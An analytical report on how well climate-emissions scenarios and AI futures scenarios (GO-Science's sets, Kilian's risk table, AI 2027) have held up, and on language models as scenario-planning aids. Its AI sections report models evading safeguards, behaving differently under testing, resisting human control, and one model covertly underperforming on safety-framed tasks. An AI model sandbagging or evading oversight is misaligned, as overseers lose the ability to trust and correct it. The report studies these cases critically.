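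By 2020 researchers were disputing whether the world was following RCP8.5. Total emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of those in the pathway. But Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, found that emissions in scenarios without climate policy had been too high, partly because the world economy had grown more slowly than assumed. The two findings are compatible because pathways that end far apart in 2100 are still close together after 15 years. A close match over that period is therefore weak evidence of which one the world will follow. Burgess told CU Boulder (2020) that policymakers should use "the most realistic scenarios possible". That is reasonable advice for choosing a forecast, but following it would leave out the extremes that a set of scenarios is supposed to cover.

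In April 2026 the scientists designing the next set of climate scenarios dropped the highest-emissions pathway. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call its emission levels "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" and took the decision as an admission that the United Nations' projections had been wrong. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr, a long-standing critic of the pathway and one of Burgess's co-authors, called the change a retreat in *The Retreat Continues* (2026).

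*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives the final figures for carbon dioxide emissions. The world emits about 126 billion tonnes in 2100 in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, and 55 billion in the new highest scenario, compared with 43.3 billion in 2026, including emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use.

Trump's criticism is unfair to the IPCC, which offered RCP8.5 as one of a set of pathways, at most one of which could come true, and not as a forecast. The criticism does apply to the many studies that called RCP8.5 business as usual, because they treated it as a forecast and it was too high. A more serious objection to the pathway itself is that the world may never have had enough recoverable coal to follow it. If so, it did not belong in the set even as an extreme, and including it made the range look wider than it should have been.

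SSP1-1.9, the lowest scenario of the previous generation, also failed. It had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which did not happen. It allowed total emissions of only about 110 billion tonnes from 2024 to 2100, compared with 310 billion in the lowest comparable new scenario. The old set can therefore look exaggerated or wishful, depending on whether one judges it by RCP8.5 or SSP1-1.9 alone.

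Van Vuuren and colleagues again decline to give probabilities. They say that their medium scenario, which extends the policies in force in 2025, is not a "most likely" one. Because it is the only one of the seven scenarios in which policy stays as it is, readers may well treat it as a forecast anyway, as they did RCP8.5.

### Traps in scoring old projections

Albright's judges agreed least about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Claims that sound definite can also be hard to score. The judges gave one of their worst ratings to the forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation, mining and other purposes. Yet the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, including one that dug a reservoir. Whether the forecast was right depends on whether "use" includes a programme that one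 country later abandoned or only normal engineering practice.

Hindsight makes unclear projections harder to judge, because a checker who knows what happened can interpret them to fit. *Global Trends 2015* described a Russia with much less power than it wanted. When Pavgi reviewed that description in December 2014, the rouble was collapsing, and David Gordon, one of the report's main authors, said that Russia was still a great power in decline. Someone checking the same passage in March 2014, when Russia had just seized Crimea, might well have marked it wrong.

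The choice of dates also affects how numerical projections compare with events. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, puts fossil emissions at about 25 billion tonnes in 2000 and just over 33 billion in 2010. Emissions grew by about 2.8 per cent a year over that period, when critics complained that the IPCC's scenarios were too low. From 2010 to 2026 growth averaged about 0.9 per cent a year, and critics complained that the scenarios were too high.

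Checkers can also get the result they want by choosing which claims to count. Albright avoided this by scoring all hundred innovations. Pavgi selected interesting passages, which is normal in journalism but means that nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Forecasters tend to score well when they grade their own predictions. Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67 per cent accurate, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78 per cent of the time. When the software engineer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions, the figure was 7 per cent. Kurzweil and Luu may have counted different predictions, a problem that fixing the list before scoring would avoid.

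Actual outcomes are more likely to fall within a very wide range, and the IPCC's ranges are wide by the end of the century. Across the four generations of scenarios that Pedersen and colleagues examined, emissions in 2100 run from roughly 11 to 128 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or from half the 1990 level to nearly six times that level. Treverton complains that planners are tempted to write scenarios as "large blobs" that sloppily cover every possible future.

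Projections can also change what people do. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that warming by 2100 will be 1.7°C lower under the new medium scenario than under RCP8.5, but they credit only about 0.7°C of this to progress in policy and technology. The rest arises because RCP8.5 was never the likely course. Warnings based on climate scenarios may have contributed to that progress, but nobody can measure how much without knowing what governments would otherwise have done.

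Some failed warnings were already wrong when they were made. The investigators found that Iraq had no active programme to build the weapons that the council had described, so the council was wrong about the present as well as the future. Its warning therefore cannot be excused on the grounds that the 2003 invasion stopped such a programme.

### What a fair test would record in advance

Planners can avoid most of these traps by writing down a few things when they publish a projection:

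- the exact wording of every claim that counts, with a date and the data that will settle it
- a probability for each claim, or how often ranges like theirs should contain the outcome
- any condition, such as no new climate policy, and what happens to the score if the world does not meet it
- the futures they considered and ruled out
- a simple baseline to compare the projection with
- who will do the scoring, preferably people who had no part in the work

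The semiconductor roadmaps and published sector/factor arrays such as Duczynski's already do part of this.

The baseline needs particular care. Suppose someone in 1990 had used a simple rule to predict fossil emissions in 2018, which turned out to be about 36.7 billion tonnes:

| Rule | Prediction for 2018 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions stay at the 1990 level | 22.7 billion tonnes | 38% too low |
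| They grow as they did from 1960 to 1990 (3% a year) | 52 billion tonnes | 41% too high |
| They grow as they did in the 1980s (1.5% a year) | 34 billion tonnes | 6% too low |

The IPCC's highest 1990 scenario was off by less than 4 per cent over 35 years. It easily beats the first two rules but only slightly beats the third, which extends a straight line through ten years of data. Someone who picks the baseline afterwards can therefore make the same scenario look either impressive or barely better than a simple extrapolation.

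## Scenarios of AI and AI-built scenarios, 2023 to 2026

Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) can go out of date within three years, whereas planners may wait thirty to check a climate scenario. Three projects have built AI scenarios in different ways. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), most of which dates from 2023, combines a few uncertainties to produce five futures. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger morphological table. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by an American research group called the AI Futures Project, is a single story with dated events.

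| Project | Dimensions | Futures | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | 5, with 2 extremes each | 32 combinations, 5 of them written up | None |
| Kilian and colleagues | 13 or 14 | Millions of combinations | Experts' ratings of likelihood and impact |
| *AI 2027* | None | 1 story with 2 endings | None for the endings, but separate forecasts for some milestones |

### The British government's scenarios

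GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly so that the results could inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its planners listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups. They gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030 and, as in Ritchey's method, compared every extreme with every other to find combinations that made no sense.

Five uncertainties with two extremes each need only 40 pair judgements, and each rejected pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations survived this consistency check. If the planners had rejected pairs at random, three or four rejections would have left about as many. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting. The vote removed 62 per cent of the remaining futures, compared with 59 per cent for the consistency check, so the experts could have dropped a believable future because they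 found it uninteresting.

GO-Science scored the five scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

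The planners left out any largely favourable future and any new British policy because they wanted officials to test policies against difficult conditions.

### Whether the 2023 set contained the world of 2026

By December 2026, AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts capability well towards the high end. Use is also high, with OpenAI alone reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Cooperation is low, and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the earlier set, describes it as increasingly fragmented.

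Access is harder to score. A few companies own the leading models, but Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download is only about three months behind the best public ones.

The high extreme for safety requires safeguards that reliably keep pace with development. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models that were hard to contain or control in tests, so a checker would probably give safety a low score.

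Of the five scenarios, the closest to what happened is "Knife's Edge", in which a large company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence. But its safety score is 4, and none of the five combines low safety with high use, because the experts reasoned that people and businesses would be more likely to use systems proven to be safe. In practice, people took up AI in enormous numbers while its developers were still struggling to control it.

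The combination of low safety and high use was among the original 32. The planners either rejected it as incoherent in the consistency check or voted for other futures they thought more useful. These would be different errors, and only the list of the 13 combinations that survived the check could show which one they made.

The text of "Knife's Edge" fits fairly well, but its safety score does not. In the scenario, evaluators cannot tell whether the system behaves well or has merely recognised that it is being tested, and some researchers fear that it could evade its safeguards. In the 2026 update, GO-Science lowered the score for this scenario's successor from 4 to 1, partly to reflect its themes more accurately.

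In "AI Disappoints", one of the five futures, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close human oversight. Capabilities had already passed that point by 2026, four years before the scenario's date.

The 2023 set also included "turning points in 2025" for each scenario, which are easier to check than the scores. In "Wild West", cheap and capable AI products from authoritarian states reached the world market. This happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushed developers towards narrow, specialised systems, but in reality the leading companies kept building general ones. In "Knife's Edge", competition between laboratories sped up development, which also happened. The correct turning points came from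 more than one scenario, so they do not show which of the five the world is following.

### What changed in the 2026 update

GO-Science kept the general method but treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. The five new scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and resists human control. GO-Science again gives no likelihoods for the scenarios.

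The update cites METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which measured the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, equivalent to doubling about every three months. GO-Science cautions that these tasks do not represent work in general.

Rapid progress also changed the scale. A capability score of 1 in the new set still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the same score describes a more advanced future than it did in 2023. Anyone comparing the sets has to read the definitions as well as the scores. There is also a small discrepancy in the access score for "Slow Burn", which is 3 in the scenario and 2 in the annex that explains the changes. Someone scoring the set in 2030 will have to decide which to use.

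### Kilian and colleagues' table of risks

Kyle Kilian's call for survey participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, describes 13 dimensions with 43 possible conditions. Another call, *AI Alternative Futures*, gives 14 dimensions. If Kilian divided the 43 conditions as evenly as possible among 13 dimensions, there would be 5,038,848 possible configurations. Comparing the conditions in pairs would take 852 judgements, or about 14 hours at one minute each.

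Kilian and colleagues asked specialists from government and business to rate conditions by their likelihood and their effect on risk. The specialists were confident that the future would involve many interacting AI systems, and less certain that one powerful agent would dominate. They were also increasingly concerned about systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence.

These ratings give planners more information than GO-Science's unrated scenarios, but they are not probabilities of whole futures. A condition that is likely on its own may be very unlikely alongside another, so separate ratings of 43 conditions are not enough to rank five million combinations.

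The confidence that there would be many interacting systems looks justified so far, since several companies now run large teams of AI agents. A table this large could probably describe the world of 2026 in some form, so a match is weak evidence that the method works. A better test would be whether the researchers kept that configuration when they judged which ones were consistent.

Other groups have combined the same methods more loosely. CFG, a European think tank, used morphological analysis and expert groups to build scenarios of advanced AI. It describes the result as a record of what it did and warns that the approach may not suit other studies. CFG is candid about this limit, but the lack of a general procedure makes it hard for another team to repeat the work and check whether it reaches the same scenarios.

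### How AI 2027's dates have fared

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. The company's systems can do all its coding by March 2027, and AI far surpasses human researchers by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company continues at full speed and humans lose control, and another in which it slows down and keeps its systems under control.

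Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, had worked at OpenAI and had written an earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the earlier story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped write *AI 2027*, so this praise is not independent.

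In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the story's first months with actual events. It expressed each numerical result as a percentage of the pace the story had predicted, and the overall figure was about 65 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, companies released agents that could shop or book travel, but few people used them, while coding agents spread much faster.

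The story was wrong about competition. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but according to the grading, the top American companies were no more than two months apart. It also had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for repairing real software, but the AI Futures Project found progress there "surprisingly slow". Flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that when OpenAI audited part of it, many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

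The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew nearly as fast as predicted. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, because it considers computing power a poorer guide to the pace of AI progress than other measures.

The choice changes the dates considerably. In the story, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace gives:

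| Pace | Climb begins | Climb ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

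Independent checks are harder to find. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasters' survey answers with what happened, but Epoch AI wrote it with the AI Futures Project. One reader of the grading objected that claims about whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, cannot be scored until something goes wrong. This criticism is fair for the 2025 claims, most of which described what the company hoped was true of its model.

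By late 2026, there was more evidence to compare with the story. In the story, OpenBrain withholds its strongest model from the public in early 2027. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already had models far more powerful than their public ones in November 2026. Later in the story, researchers suspect a model of secretly underperforming on safety research. OpenAI described something similar in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the researchers framed the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they framed it as improving capabilities. OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts, whereas the fictional model has goals of its own.

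These parallels suggest that the story predicted the order of events better than a pace of 65 per cent implies. They do not settle its main claim. AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code by December 2026, but automating all of it is harder, and the story's date for that was still three months away.

*AI 2027* contained far more claims that could be checked in its first year than any of the scenario sets, because it follows a single path. If events leave that path, the story is of little use beyond its second ending. Its vividness also risks misleading readers, because detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are.

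### Language models as scenario planners

Language models can suggest drivers, judge pairs of factors and write the final stories. Ross and Ross, for example, used a simulated panel to do the scoring in their study of German energy. The important question is whether a model's judgements are as good as an expert group's.

A fair test would give language models and human experts the same array and compare the pairs of conditions they reject as incompatible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar design for a different task. It compares language models' estimates of how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks with those of a human Delphi panel, in which experts typically revise their answers after seeing the group's. Good results on estimating risk would not guarantee good results on judging whether two conditions can coexist.

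The evidence on using AI for field anomaly relaxation (FAR) is one developer's experience. The daemon.be guide comes with a browser tool that connects to a language model on the user's computer. The model can brainstorm, score the pairs in advance, suggest warning signs and draft narratives. A setting controls how strictly it filters.

The developer found that more pairs survived when a model judged them than when human experts did, because models were very good at imagining how two conditions "could exist" together. daemon.be gives no counts, but loosening the pairwise filter even modestly can multiply the number of surviving configurations. The developer had to add further checks to reduce that number.

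The models could also be too strict. In a study of quantum computers that could break today's encryption, Claude rejected the combination of a sudden breakthrough in 2028 and rapid adoption of new encryption by 2032, on the grounds that organisations could not change their systems so quickly. The developer disagreed, remembering how engineers across the industry had worked together to repair a security flaw discovered in 2009. That repair was a much smaller job, but the pair should have passed, because Rhyne's test requires only that someone can imagine the two together.

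One example does not establish a pattern. But if models generally accept ordinary pairs and reject sudden changes, planners would have more configurations to read, and fewer of them would be surprising.

### Coyle's objection to filtering at a computer

Coyle warned that teams sitting round a computer tend not to discuss whole patterns properly. The daemon.be tool could make this worse. Someone who sees a model's score before judging a pair may accept it without question. In the whole-pattern check, every configuration starts as a "pass", so a tired group can approve hundreds by doing nothing. The guide does say this step needs human judgement, because "there is no algorithm for wholeness", and it tells users to review each configuration.

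In its most automated mode, the tool takes a short description of the subject and does the whole analysis, including writing the stories, with no need for people to debate. The developer found some of the results interesting but thought that many belonged in fiction unless an expert guided the work.

The time saved is also small, because judging the pairs takes only about a twentieth of the effort Coyle allowed for a full cycle.

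A group could keep the debate by judging the pairs before asking the model for its answers. The disagreements would give people something specific to argue about, and the record would show how often the model changed their minds.

The tool's warning signs are a more promising addition. For each step along a path, users can record an event that would suggest the world was taking it, such as a sharp fall in the number of qubits needed to break encryption. Duczynski's tree had no dates or warning signs. Including them would let planners check their work as events unfolded.
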